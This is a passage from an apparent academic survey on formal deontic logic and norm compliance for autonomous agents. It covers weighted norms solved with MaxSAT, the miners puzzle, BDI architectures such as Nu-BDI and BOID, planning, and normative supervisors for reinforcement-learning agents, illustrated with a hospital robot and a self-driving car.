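The problem is clearer when the car has a false belief. Suppose it is certain that nobody is there, but a cyclist is. The first norm requires it to move right and the second doesn't apply, so it moves right and hits the cyclist. Its cost is 0 both by its beliefs and in fact. The case isn't truthful, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the objective cost still doesn't show the mistake. An investigator would need the original norm F(r | c) to record what went wrong.

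Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss a similar case, based on the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has fasted for eight hours. Because of an error in the chart, the anaesthetist doesn't learn that her patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, and the patient dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen say she caused the death but isn't culpable, since her false belief was justified. Their logic can represent both verdicts because it has both an objective "ought" and one based on beliefs. The hospital could likewise write one set of norms in terms of the robot's beliefs, to guide its choices, and another in terms of the facts, to review those choices afterwards.

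### Handing the problem to a solver

Locality also has a computational benefit, because it lets a program translate the problem into weighted partial MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver takes a list of clauses, each of which joins atoms or their negations with "or". Some clauses are hard, meaning they must be true, and the rest are soft and have weights. The solver looks for an assignment of true and false to the atoms that satisfies every hard clause and minimises the total weight of the soft clauses that fail.

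The translation goes like this:

1. Turn the constraint on decisions into hard clauses.
2. For each norm, write down the condition under which the agent violates it. Replace everything the agent's beliefs settle by "true" or "false", so that only decision atoms remain.
3. Give each norm n a new variable z, and add hard clauses that make z true exactly when the agent violates n.
4. Add the soft clause ¬z, with the weight of n.

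For the car with the rewritten norms, let z₁ mean that the car violates the norm about moving right, z₂ that it violates the norm against moving right, and r that it moves right. The car can't rule out a cyclist, so the first norm doesn't apply and can't be violated, which gives the hard clause ¬z₁. The car violates the second norm exactly if it moves right, which gives the hard clauses ¬z₂ ∨ r and z₂ ∨ ¬r. The soft clauses are ¬z₁ and ¬z₂, with weight 1 each. Setting r to false satisfies every clause. Setting it to true makes z₂ true, which violates a soft clause of weight 1. The solver therefore returns "don't move right".

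The translation takes polynomial time. Solving the result can still take exponential time in the worst case, but the method can use existing solvers, which engineers have spent decades improving. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave implementing the translation and testing how it scales to future work, so nobody knows whether the method would meet a robot's deadlines.

The method also needs locality. When norms refer to facts the agent is unsure of, as in the first version of the cyclist example, the worst situation may differ from one decision to the next, and the translation doesn't search for it. Engesser and Ciabattoni hope to extend the translation to such problems. For now, a designer can use the solver only with norms whose violation doesn't depend on whether the agent's belief about a cyclist is true.

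### The urgent parcel with weights

In Case C the parcel is urgent and the robot knows that no nurse has authorised it to use the corridor. Two of the hospital's norms need rewriting before the method can handle them. Norm n3 in effect requires the robot to use the sterile corridor (S) or squeeze past the patient (Q), but the language doesn't allow "or" inside an obligation. The designer can add a decision atom "fast", constrain it to be true exactly when the robot does S or Q, and make it obligatory for an urgent parcel.

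Only obligations and prohibitions have weights, so the permission n4 has to become an exception in the condition of n1, as in DALMAS. To keep the problem local, the exception applies when the robot believes that the parcel is urgent and the trip is authorised. An explicit permission can remove a penalty this way, but the record no longer shows that anybody granted it.

Suppose n2 (keep a metre from people) has weight 5, n3 (deliver in time) has weight 3 and n1 (stay out of the corridor) has weight 2. Suppose also that the hospital then adds n5 (keep fire doors shut), with weight 2, and that the only way into the corridor is through a fire door. The new norm and all the weights are invented.

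| Option | Violates | Cost without n5 | Cost with n5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (wait) | n3 | 3 | 3 |
| L (lobby) | n3 | 3 | 3 |
| S (sterile corridor) | n1, and n5 once it exists | 2 | 4 |
| Q (squeeze past) | n2 | 5 | 5 |

Without n5, the robot takes the corridor, as it did under the priority order n2 above n3 above n1. With n5, the robot waits or takes the lobby if it uses the sum. If it uses a priority order with n5 at the bottom, it still takes the corridor, because being on time outranks both norms that S violates.

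A hospital could reasonably prefer the result given by the sum. To deliver an urgent parcel on time, it might accept either an unauthorised trip through the corridor or opening a fire door for an authorised trip, but not both violations together. No strict ranking of the norms can express this, because accepting each violation separately requires ranking n3 above both n1 and n5, and the robot will then also commit both together. Weights of 3 for n3 and 2 each for n1 and n5 give all three results. Weights can also imitate a strict order, as the scores in *ScenicRules* do, so they are the more flexible method.

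The sum is worse at comparing the options that remain. W delivers the parcel five minutes late and L one minute late, but each violates n3 once, so their sums are equal. The rulebook ranked L higher because it measured lateness in minutes. A designer who uses weights can add a second deadline, say 8 minutes with weight 1, which would raise W's sum to 4 and leave L's at 3.

Without such an addition, the result is the set {W, L}. Engesser and Ciabattoni define the answer as the set of all optimal decisions and give no rule for choosing among them. A MaxSAT solver will normally return just one, so the robot would act, but whether it stood behind the patient for ten minutes with an urgent parcel could depend on the order in which the solver tried its variables. The same is true in Case A, where both options cost 0. A designer needs a deliberately chosen tie-breaking rule.

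The method handles duties that arise from a violation more smoothly. If the robot must call a cleaner after entering the corridor, the method ranks entering without calling as worse than entering and calling, as long as the duty to call has positive weight.

### Ten miners and two shafts

The worst-case rule also needs examining, and philosophers have a standard example for testing it. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) describes ten miners trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner drowns.

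| Action | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0 | 10 |
| Block B | 10 | 0 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But it also seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the claim that they ought to block neither.

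Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by rejecting modus ponens for sentences of this kind. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer q from "if p then q" and p. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that a good solution doesn't have to reject the rule. Caso (2026) revisits this dispute in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*.

The miners puzzle bears on Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic because factual detachment is an instance of modus ponens. In their logic, rescuers who accept both conditional norms will believe they are obliged to block one of the shafts, without knowing which. They can still find that blocking neither has the lowest cost. The two results are consistent because an obligation in this method adds a cost to some decisions, and the optimisation determines the final advice.

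Kolodny and MacFarlane would probably object that this splits "ought" into an objective and a subjective sense, and so can't explain advice. Suppose someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers, but if they are using "ought" in different senses, they aren't contradicting each other. This is a serious objection to a theory of what "ought" means. It matters less for a decision procedure, which can add the adviser's information to the agent's beliefs and run again.

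The natural way to write the rescuers' norms doesn't give the right answer, however. It includes only two obligations, to block A if the miners are there and to block B otherwise, each with weight 1. Blocking neither shaft violates one obligation, and so does blocking the wrong shaft, so all three actions have a worst-case violation weight of 1. The designer has to add prohibitions, with weight 9, on blocking one shaft when the miners are in the other. The worst-case weights for blocking A, blocking B and blocking neither then match the numbers of deaths, 10, 10 and 1, so the rescuers block neither.

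The designer also has to represent "in B" as "not in A", because the method records beliefs only about single atoms. If each shaft had its own atom, the method couldn't record that the miners are in one shaft or the other. The worst case would cover the miners being in both shafts at once, which the rescuers know is impossible.

### Knowing that one ought to, but not how

The miners case is harder for theories based on dominance. If the miners are in A, blocking A saves all ten and is better than any other action, so by Horty's definition the rescuers ought to see to it that all ten survive. If the miners are in B, the rescuers have the same obligation but must block B to meet it. The rescuers can work this out, so they know they ought to save all ten, but they don't know which action would do so.

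*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) adds types of action to stit logic, which helps with cases like this one. The rescuers can carry out the type "block shaft A" wherever the miners are, but they can't knowingly carry out "block the shaft with the miners in it". *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (Horty, 2019) then makes the ranking of actions depend on what the agent knows. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) offers a semantics without types. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) presents a logic that also deals with Horty's puzzles.

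Ramírez Abarca and Broersen define the subjective "ought" in these logics by comparing two actions in every situation that the agent can't tell apart from the real one. An action beats another only if it is at least as good in all of these situations. This removes the duty to save all ten miners. But blocking neither shaft doesn't beat blocking A, because blocking A would be better if the miners were in A. The same is true of B. All three actions therefore count as optimal, and the rescuers have no duty to choose the safe one. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's third "ought" uses probabilities to supply that duty. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking neither saves nine miners on average and blocking one saves five.

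### Worst case or average

The worst-case rule and the average agree in the original miners case, but they can recommend different actions once the rescuers have evidence about where the miners are. Suppose the rescuers are 95% sure that the miners are in A. Blocking A then causes half a death on average, while blocking neither shaft causes one, so the average favors blocking A. But the worst case of blocking A is still ten deaths, so the worst-case rule would have them block neither shaft even if they were 99.9% sure.

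Engesser and Ciabattoni defend their rule in a footnote, arguing that assuming the best case would be unrealistic and that taking the average would be unjustified because the situations compatible with an agent's beliefs need not be equally likely. Their objection to averaging is a good one if every situation gets equal weight, but it doesn't rule out using probabilities when the agent has them, as a car with a trained cyclist detector usually does.

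*From Actions to Obligations* uses the kind of average they criticise. Its Deontic Action Model Logic gives every possible world a number for how desirable it is, simulates each action, and takes the mean over the worlds the agent considers possible afterwards. The agent ought to perform an action if no alternative has a higher mean. For the miners, blocking either shaft saves (10 + 0)/2 = 5 lives on average and blocking neither saves 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If two actions tie for the highest mean, the logic derives an obligation to perform each of them, and the paper leaves resolving such conflicts to other work. It also does not yet cover probabilities, permissions or prohibitions.

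Another example in *From Actions to Obligations* shows how much the assumption of equal likelihood can matter. A doctor, Alice, can give a patient one of two drugs. The first nearly always works, but fails completely if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time either way. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the logic treats the two possibilities as equally likely. This gives the first drug a score of 50, and so under the logic she ought to give it.

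If Alice's model distinguished a mild allergy from a severe one, there would be three worlds instead of two. The first drug would then score 33, so she ought to give the second, even though the patient's chances would be the same as before. With real probabilities, the first drug is better unless the chance of an allergy exceeds 60%. The worst-case rule is too cautious, since it would have her give the weaker drug to everybody, even if only one patient in a thousand had the allergy.

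Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic, and it follows in the logic that she ought to tell Alice. This duty comes from a condition in the formula that Alice should know of the allergy when she chooses. It doesn't come from a higher mean, because Bethany averages over both drugs that Alice might give and gets 20 whether she speaks or stays silent.

The hospital robot faces a choice of this kind if the nurse's message arrives garbled. Suppose the parcel is urgent, n5 is in force, and n1 forbids the corridor unless a nurse has actually authorised the trip. S has a penalty of 2 if the message was an authorisation and 4 if it wasn't, while L has a penalty of 3. Under the worst-case rule, the robot stays out of the corridor. If it minimises the average penalty instead, it enters whenever an authorisation is more likely than not.

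### How exact the weights have to be

The average is not simply the better rule wherever probabilities are available, because the weights must be chosen much more carefully. In the cyclist example, moving right has an average penalty of 2p, where p is the probability of a cyclist, and staying has a penalty of 1. With the weights Engesser and Ciabattoni chose, a car that minimised the average would move right even with a 40% chance that a cyclist was there, which few people would accept. The second norm would need a weight of 100 to keep the car in its place whenever the chance exceeds 1%.

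The worst-case rule gives the same advice whether that weight is 2 or 100, because it depends only on the order of the totals. Kolodny and MacFarlane cite a point by the philosopher Allan Gibbard that shows why the order isn't enough to decide what to do. A driver approaching a blind junction on a country road ought to slow down, even if there is almost certainly no car coming. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the driver could reasonably carry on. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, with a clear road at full speed best, slowing down in the middle and meeting the hazard worst. The worst-case rule therefore has the driver slow down for the puddle as well as for the car.

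The rule also depends on what the agent "can't rule out". A camera and a detector almost never bring the probability of a cyclist to exactly zero, so a car that treats every remaining chance as a possibility will almost never move right for an ambulance. In practice, somebody will set a threshold below which the car counts a cyclist as ruled out. That threshold will affect the car's decisions much as a probability would, but it won't appear among the norms.

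### Where the weights come from

Engesser and Ciabattoni assume that the designer supplies the weights. They suggest giving more specific norms higher weights than general ones, and add that when several norms interact, the designer must choose weights that reflect the intended priorities.

One way to do this is to start from verdicts. If w1, w3 and w5 are the weights of n1, n3 and n5, the hospital's view that either violation is acceptable for a punctual delivery, but not both, amounts to three inequalities: w1 < w3, w5 < w3 and w1 + w5 > w3. The smallest whole numbers that satisfy them are 2, 3 and 2, the weights used above. If no set of weights fits the committee's verdicts, the inequalities will have no solution, which is worth finding out before the robot goes into service. But the weights add no information to the verdicts, so in a situation that nobody considered, the robot is extrapolating,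 and it may decide differently under another solution, such as 3, 5 and 4.

Adding weights also assumes that the badness of one violation doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the fire door matters mainly because it keeps dirty air out of the sterile corridor. A robot that enters the corridor through that door breaks two rules but does roughly one harm, which the sum counts twice. The sum can also be too low, when two violations that are harmless alone are dangerous together.

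The total also depends on how people write the norms. If the infection-control manual repeats n1 and the designer enters both copies, the corridor's total in Case C is 4 and the robot delivers the urgent parcel late. Engesser and Ciabattoni's definition allows a designer to list both a conditional norm and the obligation it detaches, which would count a single failure twice. Repeating a norm makes no difference under a strict priority order.

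The hardest objection is moral. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe their approach as "a sort of utilitarian perspective", because it combines all violations into one measure of harm. If the hospital kept adding housekeeping norms of weight 1, the harm of every other option might reach 6, and the robot would push past the patient because the harm of doing so is only 5. Someone who thinks the patient has a right not to be jostled won't accept that enough open doors and scuffed floors could outweigh it. The hospital could meet this objection by making n2 a hard constraint, which would rule out Q, and using the weights to choose among the remaining decisions. But if the corridor were so crowded that every option, including standing still, brought the robot within a metre of somebody, the solver would find no possible decision.

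## Norms in the execution loop of programmed agents

So far the hospital robot has chosen from a given set of options: wait (W), go by the lobby (L), use the sterile corridor (S) or squeeze past the patient (Q). A working robot has to repeatedly produce its own options from its beliefs and goals. Programmers often build such agents on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The main attempts described here to add norms to that model date from 2001 to 2015.

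### How a BDI agent chooses its next step

A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, a queue of events, a library of plans and a set of intentions, which are the plans it has begun. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body. One of the robot's plans might have the trigger "a parcel arrives", the condition "the lobby is open" and the body "drive through the lobby, enter the ward, hand over the parcel". Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, describe a loop that the agent repeats:

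1. It senses new events and adds them to the queue.
2. It updates its beliefs.
3. It takes an event from the queue and finds the plans whose trigger matches.
4. It keeps the plans whose condition follows from its beliefs.
5. It selects one of these plans and adds it to its intentions.
6. It executes one step of one intention.

A step in a plan can also be a subgoal, such as "reach the ward", which becomes a new event that the agent handles with another plan. The basic model doesn't specify how the agent selects a plan in step 5.

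An agent can check norms when it decides which goals to pursue, when it selects a plan, or just before it executes an action. Checking early leaves the agent time to find another way to its goal, while checking late lets it use more recent facts. This matters if, for example, a nurse's authorisation arrives when a robot is already on its way.

### Norms that compete with goals

Sadri, Stathis and Toni, in *Normative KGP Agents*, let norms create goals that compete with the agent's own. In their example, John has £600 and plans to buy a computer for £500 when he receives a parking fine of £150. He can't afford both. The programmer sets priorities between the two kinds of goal. If norms come first, John pays the fine and perhaps upgrades his old computer with a cheaper hard disk. If his own goals come first, he buys the new computer and ignores the fine. Priorities can also differ from norm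 to norm, so that John tells the local authority about his house extension but still plants a tree that blocks his neighbour's view.

The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and others presented in 2001, represents beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires as rules. The agent starts from the facts it has observed and applies every rule whose condition holds, until nothing new follows. If two rules have conflicting conclusions, the agent follows the one whose kind ranks higher, and this ranking defines the type of agent. Obligations rank above desires in a social agent, and a selfish agent reverses that order. In a realistic agent, beliefs override everything else, so that it can't conclude that a corridor is empty just because it wants it to be.

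When several options comply with BOID's obligations, the agent's desires can decide between them. In Case A, a desire for speed would favour the lobby. In Case C, where the parcel is urgent and no nurse has authorised the corridor, ranking beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires doesn't resolve the conflict, because n1, n2 and n3 are all obligations or prohibitions. The designer also has to rank the individual rules, and the robot then breaks the lowest-ranked one.

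The amount of computation needed at run time depends on the language of the rules. Meneguzzi and colleagues report that practical systems have rarely used BOID, because it lacks robust implementations, becomes computationally demanding with more expressive languages, and makes it hard for designers to see how a large set of rules will interact. They were promoting an alternative, but the last complaint applies to any large set of rules with priorities. They also mention a simpler, related approach by Governatori and Rotolo, which keeps beliefs, intentions and obligations, and derives its conclusions in linear time because it uses propositional defeasible logic.

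### Restricting the instances of a plan

Nu-BDI adds norms at the point where the agent selects a plan. A norm in Nu-BDI obliges or forbids an action or a state of affairs. It has a condition that activates it, a condition that ends it, and optional limits on the values it covers.

The hospital's n1 could forbid the robot to use the sterile corridor from the moment it has a parcel until the parcel is both urgent and authorised. This also covers the permission n4, which Nu-BDI can't process as a separate norm. For n3, the designer can oblige the robot to deliver an urgent parcel by some route that takes at most 5 minutes. Nu-BDI accepts this because an obligation with a variable requires only one suitable value, while a prohibition with a variable rules out all of them.

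*Nu-BDI*, by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes the 2012 version, in which the agent goes through its plans and attaches the limits from the active norms to each step. If a norm forbids entering room 7, a step "enter room X" gets the limit "X is not 7", and the plan stays available for every other room. An earlier system by Meneguzzi and Luck could apply a norm only to very specific instances of a plan or to all of them.

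In its simplest form, the 2012 agent adopts the first plan whose limits it can meet. It can overlook an obligation because it attaches limits only to steps that a norm mentions. It therefore checks how a plan performs an obligatory action, but not whether the plan includes that action. For example, if the robot ought to call a cleaner, it attaches no limit to a plan that omits the call, so the plan passes.

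The procedure also seems to contain a logical slip. Suppose a norm forbids rooms 3 to 10, which the designer writes as two limits, "at least 3" and "at most 10". Read literally, the procedure negates each limit and requires both negations to hold, so the robot may enter only rooms numbered both below 3 and above 10, which is impossible. It should require only one of the negations to hold.

### Ranking plans by the norms they violate

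Meneguzzi and colleagues also wanted agents to be able to violate a norm when a task would otherwise be impossible. They therefore give each plan a utility, which rises with success and compliance and falls with violations. The 2015 version calculates it by simulating each plan:

utility = base utility + (weight of a fulfilment × number of fulfilments) − (weight of a violation × number of violations)

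Their example is a flood. Area 1 is at high risk, and areas 2 to 5 are not. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area, and send emergency services from a third area with a higher number. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from areas 2 to 4. With a base utility of 0 and both weights at 1, Meneguzzi and colleagues get these results:

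| People go to | Services come from | Evacuation norm | Emergency services norm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 2 | area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| area 3 | area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| area 3 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| area 4 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

Area 2 becomes unsafe only after the plan begins, when the agent isolates area 1. The prohibition on evacuating people to area 2 then comes into force. The 2012 procedure would miss this prohibition because it attaches limits only from norms that are already active. Simulating the plan step by step reveals the violation before anybody has moved.

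The ranking is less convincing when the best option is unavailable. If people could not go to area 3 with help from area 4, four options would tie at 0. The agent would be indifferent between sending people into danger and sending emergency services from one area too far away. The formula gives all violations the same weight, so it can't treat one norm as more important than another, as Engesser and Ciabattoni's method can.

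Rewarding fulfilments also has an odd effect, because an agent fulfils a prohibition if the prohibition ends without a violation. In the winning plan, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, and sending in the emergency services makes area 2 safe again. The plan earns a point for not evacuating people into a danger it created. Setting the weight of fulfilments to 0 removes this reward.

Suppose the hospital scores deliveries and violations as in the earlier example for Horty's theory, and fulfilments add nothing to the score. The robot then makes the same choices, taking the lobby in Case A and squeezing past the patient in Case C, where no plan complies. Raising the penalty for n2 alone won't correct this unless the hospital also changes the formula. If several plans tie for the highest utility, the algorithm selects one, but Meneguzzi and colleagues don't specify which.

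A designer can also make the agent strict by setting the base utility and the reward for fulfilments to 0 and discarding any plan with a negative utility. The robot can then abandon a simulation at the first violation, which saves time. But in Case C it would discard all four plans.

### What Nu-BDI's evaluation established

Meneguzzi and colleagues say they tested Nu-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation, and that analysis and testing show the computation it requires stays "within reasonable bounds". Their May 2015 preprint gives no experimental design, timings or success rates to support this, and they leave a detailed analysis of the computation required to future work. The table above illustrates how the method works but doesn't measure its performance.

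The algorithms show how the amount of computation grows. The 2012 version makes roughly one check per active norm for each step of each plan. With 50 plans of 10 steps each and 20 active norms, that makes about 10,000 checks, each of which may involve solving a small set of constraints. The 2015 version has to simulate every way of filling in a plan's variables. In the flood example, four low-risk areas give 6 combinations, but 100 would give 4,950.

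Published tests might also have exposed a gap in the 2015 pseudocode. The simulation lists the effects of each step and then updates the norms, but never adds those effects to the simulated beliefs. A programmer who copied it exactly would get an agent that didn't detect area 2 becoming unsafe. The formal definitions include the missing update.

### Building a plan around the norms

Nu-BDI ranks plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, instead gives the agent a planner that takes the norms into account while assembling plans from individual actions. She translates each deontic norm into temporal logic, which describes how states follow one another, and then into rules for the planner.

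Suppose the robot ought to call a cleaner if it has entered the sterile corridor, and must do so before its next delivery. In temporal terms, whenever the robot enters the corridor, a call has to come before the next delivery. A planner could keep track of this with a marker, "call owed". Entering the corridor sets the marker, calling a cleaner clears it, and starting a delivery while it is set counts as a violation. (This example is invented.)

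Panagiotidi tries two ways of giving norms to a planner. One uses a planner that accepts constraints on the whole path of a plan, and the other writes the norms into the description of the actions and their effects. She demonstrates the approach on traffic laws and connects it to 2APL, an existing language for programming BDI agents.

Meneguzzi and colleagues describe an earlier version of this framework, in which a planner minimises a cost that includes the number of norms the agent has violated and not repaired. If several plans comply, the planner selects the one with the lowest cost. If none complies, it can still return the lowest-cost plan, even though that plan violates norms.

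Planning has a further advantage in Case C, because it can find a sequence of actions that nobody wrote in advance. If the robot can call the ward, it might ask for authorisation and then use the corridor, which turns Case C into Case B. A system that only ranks W, L, S and Q would not find this sequence.

An agent that plans at run time has to search for a plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues object that classical planning is NP-complete for some types of problem, and say that Nu-BDI avoids this by simulating existing plans of limited length. The search may not noticeably delay a hospital robot with a few dozen actions, but a robot in a large building with many moving obstacles could miss its deadline while still planning.

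### Checking each action before it runs

A rescue robot may join a different team after every disaster, and each team may have its own norms, such as whether the robot can clear rubble unsupervised. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a mechanism for norms like these, which the programmer can't know in advance. The mechanism leaves the agent's decision program unchanged and adds a layer that checks each action the program proposes.

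They write norms in linear temporal logic. In their example, a robot that has surveyed a room must notify the other searchers before it goes to another room:

□(surveyed → (notify before leave))

The box means "always". A standard translation turns the formula into rules about single states and pairs of successive states, with the help of an extra marker, "waiting". The main rules are:

- In a surveyed room, the robot has either just notified the others or is waiting.
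- If it is waiting, its next action must not be to leave.
- If it is waiting, then after its next action it has either notified the others or is still waiting.

Before an action runs, the layer predicts the resulting state and checks that one transition against the rules. If the program proposes to leave too early, the check fails. The layer can then allow another action the program would accept. It can also insert an action the rules require, in this case notifying the others, even if the program has no plan for it.

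The example norm applies again at every moment the robot spends in the surveyed room. If the robot notifies the others, moves some rubble and then wants to leave, it has to notify them again. A designer who wanted one message per room would have to add "and it has not yet notified them" to the condition.

The 2013 layer inserts only actions that some rule requires, which can leave the robot stuck. Suppose that in Case A the robot's program, written for speed, accepts only S or Q. Norms n1 and n2 forbid both and require nothing else, so the robot halts although the lobby is free. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) fixes this by letting the layer insert any compliant action when the program offers none. The robot can now take the lobby, but it could also wait or drive in circles, because the layer doesn't rank the actions it can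 insert.

The 2015 version also has a special action, "wait", which changes nothing in the agent's surroundings. Norms in this language can't refer to "wait", so they can't forbid it directly, but an obligation to do something else immediately still rules it out.

### When the check finds nothing

For Case C, the designer can write n3 as a rule that the next action must be S or Q when the robot has an urgent parcel. No action then passes the check, so the robot stops in front of the patient. This is much the same as waiting, except that the robot has no plan to move on.

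Van Riemsdijk and colleagues give the example of a care robot. A patient's family requires it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and a physician requires it to hold a device whenever asked. If the family arrives just as the physician asks, the robot stops. It has complied *weakly*, because none of its actions violated a norm, but both the family and the physician will say it disobeyed them. An agent complies *strongly* only if it never has to stop in this way. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the choice of which norm to violate to future work.

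What they offer is a way to recognise some sets of norms that never force an agent to stop. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove this for sets that contain only:

- prohibitions on the next action;
- obligations to perform an action next, if the agent can always perform it and no two of them apply at once; or
- norms of the form "do a before b".

A hospital could use this result before the robot goes into service. With n1 and n2 alone, the robot will never have to stop; n3 makes Case C possible. However, the guarantee covers only compliance, not usefulness. A robot subject only to prohibitions can comply by waiting forever, and the rescue robot can comply by never leaving the first room.

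The check considers only the next transition, which takes less computation than searching ahead but can lead an agent into a conflict between norms. Suppose the care robot must save its records before it leaves a room. Under what van Riemsdijk and colleagues call a *lazy* strategy, it puts off such duties until the last moment. When the family comes in, it must leave at once but may not leave before saving. A *greedy* strategy, which performs duties as early as possible, avoids this conflict but can fail elsewhere. If a norm forbids the robot to recharge between announcing a delivery and completing it, a robot that announces early may run out of power. The 2015 version is in effect lazy, because its layer inserts actions only when the program has no compliant action available.

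Neither paper reports running times. With simple norms, the computation per action should grow roughly with the number of norms. But the 2013 definition lists every combination of ways to satisfy the rules that apply, and each additional rule with two alternatives can double the length of that list.

### How much deontic logic is left

These systems keep different parts of deontic logic:

| | Van Riemsdijk and colleagues | Nu-BDI | Norm-aware planning |
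|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation and prohibition | conditions on the next action | labels on an action or a belief | temporal conditions on a plan |
| Explicit permission | none | set aside | ignored in a later version |
| Violation | the agent stops | the agent records it as a belief | the plan costs more |
| Duties after a violation | left to a separate module | possible in principle | norms that apply after a violation |

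The mechanism of van Riemsdijk and colleagues keeps the least of deontic logic. Its norms contain no operator for "ought" and directly describe how the agent is to behave. They resemble the stop-sign rule that the self-driving car's programmer wrote as a necessity, except that they remain separate from the program and can change while the agent is running. Nu-BDI keeps the idea that an agent can break a norm that still applies. It records the violation as a belief, which a designer could use to activate a further norm, such as a duty to call a cleaner.

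Nu-BDI and the action-checking layer don't derive obligations from other obligations, so they avoid Ross's paradox and the explosion that follows a conflict in standard deontic logic. For the same reason, the robot in Case B never concludes that it ought to use the corridor. It checks the options and finds that only the corridor violates no norm. This is enough for choosing an action, but an auditor who wants to know the robot's duties would need a separate tool.

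The simulation can also hide the cause of a conflict. Meneguzzi and colleagues define a conflict as a clash between two norms, such as an obligation and a prohibition that cover the same action. Like the pairwise test in Horty's defaults, this definition can miss the three-way conflict in Case C. The simulation will show that every plan violates at least one norm, but not that the hospital's norms cannot all be satisfied together.

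Losing explicit permission is more serious for agents that adopt norms at run time. In both Nu-BDI and the action-checking layer, n4 survives only as an exception inside n1. Suppose the hospital later sends the robot a new norm, "no vehicles in sterile areas", without repeating the exception. In Case B, using the corridor then violates the new norm even though a nurse has authorised it. The robot can't tell whether the hospital meant to withdraw the nurse's power to authorise or forgot about it, because its norms don't record that the power existed.

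## Norms as constraints on learned policies

The agents in the previous section follow plans that programmers wrote or a planner assembled. Many robots instead learn by trial and error. A programmer specifies a reward, such as points for each delivery, and the robot learns which actions earn the most. It has no library of plans for a norm to restrict, so a designer has to apply the norms either to its actions or to the way it learns.

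### States, rewards and policies

The standard model for such an agent is a *Markov decision process*. It has four parts:

- a set of states, such as "the robot is at the lobby door with an urgent parcel";
- the actions available in each state;
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
- a reward, which is a number attached to each state, or to each action in a state.

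"Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. How the agent got there makes no difference.

A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value in a state s is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V_π(s) = the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀ = s

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, then 100 points ten steps from now are worth about 35 points today.

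*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high value when the agent has to discover the rewards as it acts. In Q-learning, a common version, the agent tries out actions and estimates, for each action in each state, the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. This estimate is the action's learned value, usually written Q (unrelated to the Q that stands for squeezing past the patient). Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest learned value.

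Suppose the hospital deducts one point for every minute a delivery takes. If we ignore the discount, the robot will learn values of about −10 for waiting (W), −6 for the lobby (L), −2 for the sterile corridor (S) and −1 for squeezing past (Q). It will squeeze past the patient in all three cases.

### Why a reward alone is not enough

If the robot also loses points for violations, it will still violate a norm whenever doing so saves enough time, like the earlier robot that counted each violation as four extra minutes. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) also objects that a small change to the norms can mean training the agent again from scratch, and that the learned values don't show why an action complies.

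Many norms also depend on the past. The norm "Call a cleaner if you have been in the sterile corridor" can still apply after a robot has moved to the ward, but the reward for being in the ward is the same whether or not the robot came through the corridor. A designer can add the missing history to the state, but has to know which parts the norms will depend on. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cite proofs that a single numerical reward can't express some common goals.

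### A supervisor between the agent and its policy

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues leave the trained agent as it is and add a module they call the normative supervisor. Each time the agent has to act, the following happens:

1. The agent reports its current state and the actions open to it.
2. A translator turns the state into facts, such as the positions of nearby people.
3. A second translator turns the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic.
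4. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
5. The supervisor removes the actions that don't comply and returns the rest.
6. The agent takes the action with the highest learned value among those that remain.
7. If none remains, the supervisor scores every action and returns those with the best score. The agent again chooses among them by learned value.

Norms rarely refer to the movements a robot can make, so the designer also needs "counts as" rules. The researchers tested the supervisor in the video game Pac-Man, where the norm forbids eating ghosts but the agent can only move in four directions or stop. Under one rule, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within one square of where Pac-Man would arrive. If eating the ghost is forbidden, the prover derives that moving north is forbidden too. The rule therefore forbids every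 move that admits eating a ghost, in Shi's sense, including moves that don't ensure it because the ghost might move away.

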